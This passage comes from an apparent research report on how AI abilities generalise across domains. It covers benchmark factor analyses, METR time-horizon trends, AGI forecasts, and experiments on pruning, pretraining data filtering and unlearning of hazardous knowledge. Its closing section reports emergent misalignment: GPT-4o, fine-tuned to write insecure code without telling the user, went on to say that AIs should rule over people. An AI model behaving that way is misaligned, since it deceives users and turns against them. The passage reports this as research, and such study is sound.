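If the correlations were only due to newer models being better, they should disappear among models of the same age. To test this, Krakauer first subtracted the average trend over time from each score. All ten correlations between the five tests remained positive, averaging 0.71, and the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%. He then separately analysed two periods with seven models each. The first component explained 92% of the variance for March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% for April to September 2024, both well above the 58% that chance sometimes produces.

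The correlations therefore remain among models of the same age, at least for those released up to 2024. But models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and cost. A developer with ten times the money can buy more data in every domain, as D's developer did, so a general factor among these models could still arise without transfer.

Kearns measured how much of the pattern comes from size. Across his 4,395 models, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the score that a model's number of parameters would predict. Size therefore leaves much of the pattern unexplained. Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of training, since developers can train a small model on more or better data than a large one.

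Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is a proxy for model size. He studies construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A model may score high on a set of mathematics problems, for example, because it can do mathematics or because it has seen the answers. When Kearns ran an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. In his own statistical model, which includes size and relates ability to scores with a curve instead of a straight line, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

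Including size can't explain why the dominant factor split up, however, because Kearns got almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%) when he used the curve without size. Size also accounted for less than half the variation in the dominant factor. His model predicted scores on left-out tasks with a smaller average error than the method of Ruan and colleagues (1.16 compared with 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant. The thesis gives a good reason to control for size and shows how much the number of factors depends on the form of the analysis.

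### Did the general factor weaken when reasoning models arrived?

Krakauer's main claim is that the general factor rose and then fell. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each period separately, using scores on four tests: MMLU, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
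| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

In 2023 most developers were improving models the same way, by making them larger and training them on more text. The last period covers the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Krakauer thinks developers had begun to specialise, and that a second dimension was emerging that separates models that search at length for an answer from those that rely on recall.

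This would fit the contingent world, but the result is only suggestive because the last group holds just four models. Even with seven models on these four tests, one random shuffle of the scores in twenty gives a first component of 64%, and chance has more influence with only four models. Krakauer says the data are too few for a statistical test of the last period. When he adds models one at a time and analyses them all together, the first component stays above 90%, but the many earlier models would hide a recent change.

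The fall from 92% to 80% is based on more models, but it may partly reflect the different lengths of the periods. Krakauer assumes that progress within a period is negligible. Yet scores in competition mathematics rose by an average of 34 points a year, and the second period lasted thirteen months, compared with six for the third. A longer period includes a wider range of models, which raises correlations. By late 2024 the best models were also close to full marks on some of the tests, and small differences between scores that high are mostly noise.

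Krakauer also subtracted the general component from the scores on five tests and found that seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence that gains in one ability come with losses in another, but the subtraction alone would produce an average of about −0.25. Because the component weights the five tests almost equally, subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's own average, and a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on others. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with difficult science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests smaller groups of related skills beneath the general factor.

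### Uneven abilities

A strong general factor means that models that do better than others on one test tend to do better on the rest. It doesn't mean that a model is equally good at everything, since all of the models may be excellent at mathematics and very poor at something else.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure this unevenness. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score models on ten broad abilities taken from research on human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing new long-term memories.

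Factor analysis cannot detect a shared weakness of this kind. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary and so can't correlate with scores on other tests. Researchers would leave the test out, and the general factor would look just as strong.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a less extreme case when they gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The tests were a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and a puzzle in which the model finds the missing piece in a grid of patterns. The models' overall scores correlated strongly with their averages on standard benchmarks (0.86). Scores on the picture version of the pattern test had almost no correlation with those averages (0.09), though with ten models the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7.

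The tasks that were difficult for the models also differed from those that were difficult for people. People averaged 81% on the picture puzzles, but small groups of them averaged only about 44% on similar puzzles written in letters and symbols. The models generally did better with symbols than with pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues compared how hard each version of the three tests was for people and for each model. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had an order of difficulty close to the human one. For the other eight models, a high score on tasks that people find hard did not predict how they would do on tasks that people find easy.

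## Forecasts and expert surveys: what changes when skills improve together

If models that are better at mathematics are usually better at programming too, a forecaster can try to predict one number instead of many. This was not possible with narrow systems. Programs overtook the best human players at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019, and nobody could have predicted the date for Go from how fast chess programs improved. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* makes the same point about test scores. In 2013 a forecaster could have estimated speech recognition scores for 2015, but would have had no sign that reading comprehension scores would rise quickly after 2016.

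With general-purpose models, a forecaster can predict a shared measure of capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and then estimate how far each kind of task lags behind it. If the lags are stable, progress in programming helps predict when other domains will improve. If each domain improves only when developers buy training data for it, the forecaster still has to predict each domain separately.

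### Three older predictions

Economist Robin Hanson and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson thought that a mind's ability comes mostly from a large store of content (facts, habits, tricks for particular problems) and that its architecture matters less. He thought Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense knowledge by hand since 1984, was taking a reasonable approach. In his view, progress is the sum of many small contributions from many developers. Yudkowsky expected a few insights into general architecture to matter most. He thought a project that had them could improve at everything at once, including improving itself, and get far ahead of the rest of the world.

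Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the subject in 2017, after DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero. It learned Go from self-play alone and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, because the program played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go. Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools that do specific tasks better than people, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero another of these tools and doubted that it was close to the last one needed.

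Hanson was right about AlphaGo Zero, whose weights were no use outside Go. On the wider question, he and Yudkowsky were each about half right. One architecture, the transformer, now handles text, code and images, and hand-entered knowledge has played little part in its success, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But the models needed a great deal of content, first most of the written web and then training environments for one skill after another. Neither predicted that a simple learning method would absorb this content by itself. As Hanson expected, progress has also been spread across several companies, usually within months of each other. Yudkowsky's claim about self-improvement is harder to judge because the relevant evidence is only now arriving.

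In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. He expected developers to build a growing range of services that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. The system as a whole would have general ability because it could develop a new service whenever someone wanted one, without needing a single agent that could do everything. Developers have since taken a different approach, and the same weights now translate, write programs and play games. People still mostly give models bounded tasks, though, which is closer to what Drexler described. He also expected AI to speed up AI research without first becoming an independent researcher. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff at Anthropic said in autumn 2026 that research there advanced mainly with AI assistance and not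 through fully autonomous contributions.

Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI Safety from First Principles*, distinguished two ways for an AI to become good at a task. It can train on that task directly, or it can learn broadly from other tasks and generalise to the new one with little further training. He compared direct training to electricity, which people had to adapt to each use separately. He expected direct training to work first for many tasks, but thought that some important jobs have too little training data. Nobody can give a model a million attempts at running a company, so an AI chief executive would have to generalise from other tasks.

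Developers use both routes on the same model, and they still disagree about how far reinforcement learning generalises. Ngo's distinction is probably the most useful of the three for forecasting. It gives forecasters a reason to look at tasks with scarce data and slow feedback, because a trend in programming can't predict performance on such tasks unless models generalise.

### Measuring different domains in human time

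METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, supplied a unit that can be used in many domains. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. It says how difficult the tasks are and nothing about how long the model works on them. The curve behind it, in the form given by METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), is equivalent to

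$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and $\beta = 1$, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ greatly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 as an example. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

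METR's original tasks were nearly all in software and research. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the curve to nine existing benchmarks in other domains, without new experiments.

| Domain | 50% horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use by screen and mouse | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
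| Tesla's self-driving software | measured by distance between interventions | about 20 months |

Progress was exponential or faster in every domain that METR could measure. Computer use trailed by a factor of roughly 50 but was improving at about the same rate, so it was around two years behind.

To find a horizon, METR needs to know how long each task takes a person and how often each model succeeds. Where a benchmark's results were broken down by difficulty, METR estimated both $h$ and $\beta$. Where only an overall score was available, as for the computer-use test OSWorld, METR assumed the average slope from its own software tasks and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. The human times were often rough. For one mathematics benchmark, a METR researcher timed himself on 28 problems, and for a programming benchmark he relied on how long similar problems had taken him while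 preparing for job interviews. The driving data came from Tesla owners, who may switch the system on mainly where they expect it to work well.

The method also fails where longer tasks aren't harder. Models did nearly as well on questions about hour-long videos as on questions about short ones, so METR gave no horizon for video. The price of a freelance programming job hardly predicted whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, even though price should reflect the hours of work.

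The choice of domains is a deeper problem. Researchers build benchmarks for tasks that models can almost do, and they prefer tasks that a program can score, which are also the easiest to train on. METR points out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that none of the nine benchmarks covers much of either.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI had already pointed out how misleading one domain can be. His *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025) cites his colleague Tamay Besiroglu's observation that a forecaster who measured time horizons on chess would have credited the computers of the early 1990s with horizons of hours or days. Those programs could only play chess, so their horizon had no bearing on any other task. In most of METR's comparison, by contrast, a single model takes the programming, science and mathematics tests. This makes it more plausible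 that performance across the domains will improve together, whether through transfer or coverage.

### A domain that is 50 times behind

Suppose the best model has a horizon of eight hours in software and just under ten minutes in some other domain, a factor of 50. Both horizons double every four months. Since

$$\log_2 50 \approx 5.64$$

the slower domain needs 5.64 doublings to reach the present software horizon, which takes 5.64 × 4, or about 23 months. A large gap in ability therefore becomes a fairly short gap in time. This is the main reason why people who trust these trends aren't reassured by a list of things that models do badly.

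The conclusion depends heavily on equal doubling times.

| Doubling time in the slower domain | Time to reach today's software horizon | Software's lead by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 17 months | 19 times |
| 4 months | 23 months | 50 times |
| 6 months | 34 months | about 350 times |

At the 20 months that METR found for Tesla, catching up with today's software horizon would take more than nine years.

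Doubling times could differ between domains for several reasons. A lag caused by one missing skill may end suddenly. In a sample of failed OSWorld attempts, over 75% involved clicking in the wrong place, so a model that already plans well would improve if it could locate things on the screen more accurately. A domain where each attempt takes months gives developers little training data, and its horizon may grow much more slowly. If computer use improves because developers buy practice environments for it, the trend will last only as long as they keep buying them.

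The example can now be partly checked against results in computer use. In May 2025 the best OSWorld score was 42.5%, compared with about 72% for people, and Ho expected it to pass 85% by the end of the year, but it didn't. Anthropic reported 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, on a corrected version of the test. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4, slightly above the human score.

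METR's curve can be used to convert OSWorld scores roughly into human time. A typical OSWorld task takes a person a little under two minutes, or about two and a half after METR's adjustment for people who fail. With METR's assumed slope, a score of 42.5% corresponds to a horizon of about 2 minutes and a score of 75.0% to about 9 minutes, so the horizon doubled roughly every four months. Over nearly the same period, the software horizon rose from about two hours to about twelve. It was around 65 times as long as the computer-use horizon at the start and 80 times as long at the end. That difference is within the error of such a calculation, so computer use kept pace with software, as METR's comparison suggested it would.

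AI is further behind on physical tasks. A later note for METR, by a main contributor to the original horizon paper, put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

### How firm is the software trend?

A lag behind software helps with forecasting only if the software trend is reliable. In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, compared with 196 days for the period since 2019. These changes came mostly from the choice of tasks within a single domain.

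The choice of success rate matters as well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

Between the two models, the horizon grew by a factor of 2.4 at one level and 1.4 at the other. The 12-hour estimate is also uncertain, with a range of 5 to 61 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs tasks a model can't do to find its limit, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. By May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

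Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons rose through this range between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, so some of the apparent acceleration around 2024 may reflect the tasks rather than faster progress. *How to game the METR plot* goes further and argues that the steady doubling of horizons almost follows from the assumed curve, because solving one more long task is enough to keep a new model on the trend line.

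Capability also has no natural unit for measuring how fast progress is. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* observes that the Epoch index rises in roughly a straight line while time horizons curve sharply upwards, and that both show essentially the same progress on different scales. If hours of horizon measured ability directly, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. This is a problem for forecasts that "capability" will double, but not for forecasts of when a model will do a particular task.

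### The sceptics, and the evidence from real work

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that language models will lead to general intelligence, objected to the alarm over METR's chart in May 2026. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argued that a 50% success rate is a low bar when the main weakness of these models is unreliability. He also argued that a 16-hour horizon in software doesn't mean a model can do most things a person can do in 16 hours. He doubted, for instance, that it could watch a new film and discuss the plot sensibly. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, added that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of people.

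Yann LeCun objects that models trained mainly on text lack an understanding of how the physical world behaves, and he often mentions that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. If he is right, some skills will continue to lag however well models do at programming. Tesla's slow progress supports him less than it seems to, because Tesla trains its driving software separately. That progress shows how hard driving is for a narrow system and doesn't measure what general-purpose models can do.

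METR concedes much of this. It expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and says that its tasks are cleaner than real work. METR's note on limitations defends the long-run growth rate, not the horizon of any particular model. The reply to Marcus is then that a short horizon in some domain matters less if it keeps doubling. That is a good reply for domains where someone has measured the doubling, such as computer use, but nobody has measured it for discussing films.

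The laboratories' internal figures allow a more direct test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how often its agents completed research tasks of different lengths on their own. The two lower rows come from fitting METR's curve to these figures, with each group of tasks placed at its middle length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
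| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The last row is the least reliable because it extends the curve well beyond the two groups of tasks, but it helps explain how people can read the same evidence so differently. At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while at 80% it barely moved.

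In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam focuses on the 80% level and estimates that the horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. METR had expected a gap because an expert who knows the project works much faster than the newcomers who set its human times, but it put the difference at up to ten times. Naam's claim that the gap is growing matters most, because if it is right, the 23-month calculation doesn't apply to reliable real work.

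OpenAI's figures also vary by type of task. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. All these tasks are AI research at one company, and a forecaster with only an average for "research" would get the success rate wrong for each type.

METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and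 did worse than people. Both tasks resemble the work of Ngo's company director, because answers can't be checked quickly and so there is little to train on. The results show that judgement lags, but without earlier measurements of the same tasks, they can't show whether it is catching up.

### What surveys and markets mean by general

A forecast of "general AI" has to say which tasks count and how well a system must do them. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on the first "weakly general" AI. A single system has to do all of the following:

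- pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person
- score at least 90% on a hard set of questions about what pronouns refer to
- do better than three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the first level of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

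The system must also be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress in the game. This rule is meant to keep developers from bundling four narrow programs. The conditions date from 2020, when combining these skills seemed to require a general system. A developer could now meet them just by covering each tested skill in training. Someone must also run the tests and announce the result, which may delay the date.

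Metaculus's harder question, on the first general AI system, requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, score highly on a broad examination and on programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. The last condition adds robotics, where progress has been slower.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June. The survey's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

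AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. It asked some when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | first general AI system | October 2032 |
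| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | every occupation | 2116 |

(Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.)

The dates span almost ninety years, and much of the difference comes from the definitions. The first row requires a system to have only four skills, while the fourth requires it to beat very good professionals at every kind of office work. A forecast for the fourth row therefore depends on the domain where progress is slowest, and the shared trend is least informative about that domain.

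The wording of a question also affects the forecasts. The researchers estimated that machines would be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task, even though occupations consist of tasks. Most of them can't have been deriving their answers from a consistent model of how skills improve together. The estimates also changed a lot between surveys. A year earlier, the estimated date for every task had been 2060.

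### The forecasts of November 2026

All of these figures predate METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which prompted many forecasters to revise their dates. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Infobae gives METR's range for the increase as 1.3 to 3 times. METR acknowledges that the index behind the estimate may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence because Anthropic had it removed from the published version.

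Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected some of the reactions. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects an intelligence explosion (rapid self-improvement by AI) in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months. Mother Jones describes such early dates as outliers even among people who worry about extreme risks.

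These forecasters mostly mean something narrower than the surveys do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes an AI that can fully automate AI research from one that can do all digital tasks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of the first in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Automating AI research requires only the skills that such research uses, several of which are among the fastest to improve, so it could happen while models are still poor at nursing or driving. Other skills would then follow quickly only if automated researchers could shorten the lags. They could generate training data and design better learning methods on computers, but for many physical and social skills they would still have to wait for real-world results.

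## Experiments on confining what a model learns to one domain

Anyone worried about an AI that automates AI research might prefer one that writes excellent programs but knows nothing about pathogens or politics. It would be cheaper to run, and its developers would have fewer abilities to monitor. The leading models are far more general. To build a confined model, a developer could train it on one domain from the start, cut a general model down, or leave the unwanted domain out of the training data. Researchers have tried each of these on a small scale. They have also studied whether behaviour learned in one domain stays there, and those results are quite different.

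### A problem that networks learn only with broader training

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) devised a puzzle on which narrow training fails. It is based on parity, which is whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The row 1 0 1 1 contains three ones, so its parity is odd. The network receives 64 bits and four switches. Each switch has its own group of four bits among the 64, but the network isn't told which ones. If only one switch is on, the correct answer is the parity of its group. If all four are on, the answer is the parity of all 16 bits in their groups combined.

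On the 16-bit problem, a network that has found 15 of the right bits still does no better than a coin toss, because the last bit can always flip the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to pick 16 bits from 64 but only 635,376 ways to pick four, so the four-bit problems are far easier. A network that has learned all four of these smaller problems can solve the 16-bit problem by combining their answers.

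Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the 16-bit problem alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. When they mixed in the four small problems, 27 of 40 learned it, usually within 200 million examples. Networks with one hidden layer instead of two succeeded less often (19 of 40) and much more slowly, probably because a second layer can combine the parities the first computes.

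The networks needed the easier problems even with a practically unlimited supply of 16-bit examples, so scarce data can't be the reason. If many real skills are like this, a developer who wants a strong narrow model may have to train a broad one first. Michaud and colleagues don't claim that many are. They call their task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. AlphaZero also became superhuman at chess by playing only chess, although its self-play opponents started weak and grew stronger, which may have helped it in the same way as the easier problems.

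### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

A developer who has to train a model broadly could still remove the unwanted skills afterwards, for example by pruning. The developer switches off each neuron in turn, measures how much the error on the wanted task changes, deletes the neurons that affect it least, and repairs the damage with a little more training on the wanted task.

Pruning gives a narrow model only if different skills use different neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of parity problems, then pruned them as much as possible while keeping the ability to solve one family. A small amount of further training often restored some of the ability to solve the other. The two skills were entangled in some networks and fairly separate in others, depending on the networks' random initial weights.

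More training on the wanted family separated them better when it came with a penalty on the weights:

$$R = \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains the weights that lead into and out of one neuron. The penalty pushes these weights toward zero with the same force however small they get, whereas a more common penalty, on the squares of the weights, weakens as a neuron shrinks and leaves many small neurons behind. Neurons that the wanted task doesn't need therefore shrink to zero. After this treatment, the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

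They then tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, into a specialist in predicting Python code. Deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python, once the model had trained a little more. Apparently the model had no separate set of Python neurons, or none that their method could find.

Pruning was nevertheless the most efficient way to get a small specialist. Given the same amount of Python to train on, the pruned model did better than a small network trained from random weights and one made by distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each next word. Pruning also did best in a test on recognising handwritten even digits. This fits what Hernandez and colleagues found about pretraining, since a pruned network keeps some of what the general model learned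 and the others start with none of it. However, Michaud and colleagues did not test what their pruned models could still do outside Python, so the models may have kept abilities in other domains.

They also raise the question of whether a general model's abilities come from many separate mechanisms, each for its own kind of task, or from a single unified algorithm. If the mechanisms are separate, it should be possible in principle to extract one, but if there is a single algorithm, a narrow model may never be as strong as a general one. The random deletions don't settle this, because separate mechanisms can be spread over the same neurons.

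### Leaving a domain out of the training data

Knowledge removed from a finished model has often returned after a little further training. Developers can avoid this by filtering the pretraining data so that the model never learns the subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train models that lacked biology knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They removed every document that contained several terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the total, and replaced these documents so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text. The standard multiple-choice test can overstate a model's knowledge, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model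 never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did a similar experiment at Anthropic with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed single tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about growing vegetables indoors mentions food poisoning once, their filter can hide those words and keep the rest.

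| Study | Parameters | Missing subject | Score on that subject | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | weapons-related biology | about chance on the stricter test | no visible loss outside biology |
| Chen and colleagues | not published | weapons of mass destruction | 30.8%, down from 33.7% (chance is 25%) | no significant loss |
| Rathi and Radford | up to 1.8 billion | medicine | about chance on two medical exams | slight loss in biology |

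The unfiltered model in Anthropic's experiment scored only 8.7 points above chance, and filtering removed a third of that margin. The remaining two thirds could come from documents that the filter missed or from ordinary science. The classifier that was most accurate on artificial documents did not help as a second check on real ones. When it was added, the filtered model did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered model. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents they had used to compare classifiers.

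Rathi and Radford also expressed the loss in terms of computing power. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both gaps grew with model size.

At these sizes, a model's knowledge of medicine comes overwhelmingly from medical text in its training data. The filtered models improved at medical text as they grew, but more slowly than models trained on it, so they fell further behind. Their improvement is probably because larger models are better at picking up medicine from biology and chemistry, which would fit Hernandez and colleagues' finding that larger models got more out of pretraining on another domain.

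Filtering also held up better than removal after training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, and the models still resisted relearning it. Methods applied after training failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Someone with enough money and data could presumably fine-tune for longer, and the researchers think good data would be harder to get than money.

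A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. After the same training, Rathi and Radford's filtered models refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and they refused few other questions. To refuse, a model apparently only needs to detect that the subject is unfamiliar.

Outsiders know little about how developers filter the training data of the largest models. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weights model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the companies avoid revealing details, partly for competitive reasons.

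All of these filters depend on recognising the unwanted text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a method that can work even when some of that text is missed. The method reserves part of the network for the unwanted subject, lets text labelled as belonging to that subject change only that part, and deletes the part after training. Unlabelled text on the same subject also mostly changed the reserved part, perhaps because that part already handled similar text. In models trained on Wikipedia, the method removed biology with less loss of other knowledge than two filters did. One filter dropped only biology articles, while the other also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science, because a filter may have to remove related subjects to catch the biology facts they contain.

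### When a model can rebuild what it never learned

Even if a filter removes everything about a subject from a model's training data, a user can still paste a textbook chapter into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary, because they could still read and use facts missing from their training. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, largely prevented the models from using the summaries, but it failed when the researchers also fine-tuned the models.

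The training data may also still contain hints about the missing facts. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a language model on distances between known cities and an unnamed one. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer questions about it, without seeing the distances again or reasoning in writing. Other models inferred from individual coin flips that a coin was biased. A developer who removes every document that states a dangerous fact may therefore leave enough evidence for a model to infer it.

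A model might also derive the fact from general knowledge. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that a model with enough chemistry and reasoning ability can work out a forbidden recipe it has never seen. Never training on the recipe would then not be enough to prevent this, and no method of removing it afterwards could do better. The only remedy in the training data would be to leave out some of the chemistry too, which many users need for harmless purposes.

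How serious this is depends on the kind of knowledge. Someone who has forgotten the formula for the area of a triangle can work it out again, but the dose of a drug has to be found by experiment. Medical exams are full of facts like drug doses, which may be why the medical filter worked so well. History is the extreme case, because nobody could work out who won an election in 1952 from what was known in 1930. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters only on text from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model's surprise was much higher for events after 1930, and highest for those of the 1950s and 1960s.

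Filtering should therefore work best for facts that people have to look up and worst for methods that a good reasoner can reinvent. The experiments probably overstate its effectiveness a little, because none of the filtered models could reason at length, whereas the leading models of late 2026 can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people. Nobody has published a test of how much of a missing subject such a model could reconstruct or find with a search engine.

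### Why it is harder to filter out a tendency

Developers also want to remove tendencies, such as insulting users or drawing violent pictures, but filtering has worked less well for this. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes image generators trained after researchers removed every picture labelled unsafe from the data. In one comparison, such a generator still produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time. Further training on only safe pictures raised the rate to 25.3%. The paper argues that pictures missed by the filter do not explain the remaining unsafe output.

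O'Brien and colleagues noticed a similar contrast in language models. Filtering out toxic text had sometimes made models easier to prompt into bad behaviour, while filtering out weapons-related biology made them durably ignorant of it. They speculate that precise facts come from a small share of documents and a model can't produce them without having learned them. Being rude or dishonest requires no special knowledge, and ordinary novels and arguments contain enough examples for a model to learn both.

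### How training on bad code spread to other subjects

If a tendency can arise without data aimed at it, it may also spread from one domain to another. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a case of this by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and didn't tell the user. Nothing in the data mentioned politics, violence or AI, but the model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, for example saying that AIs should rule over people. It did so about a fifth of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did. The effect is known as emergent misalignment.

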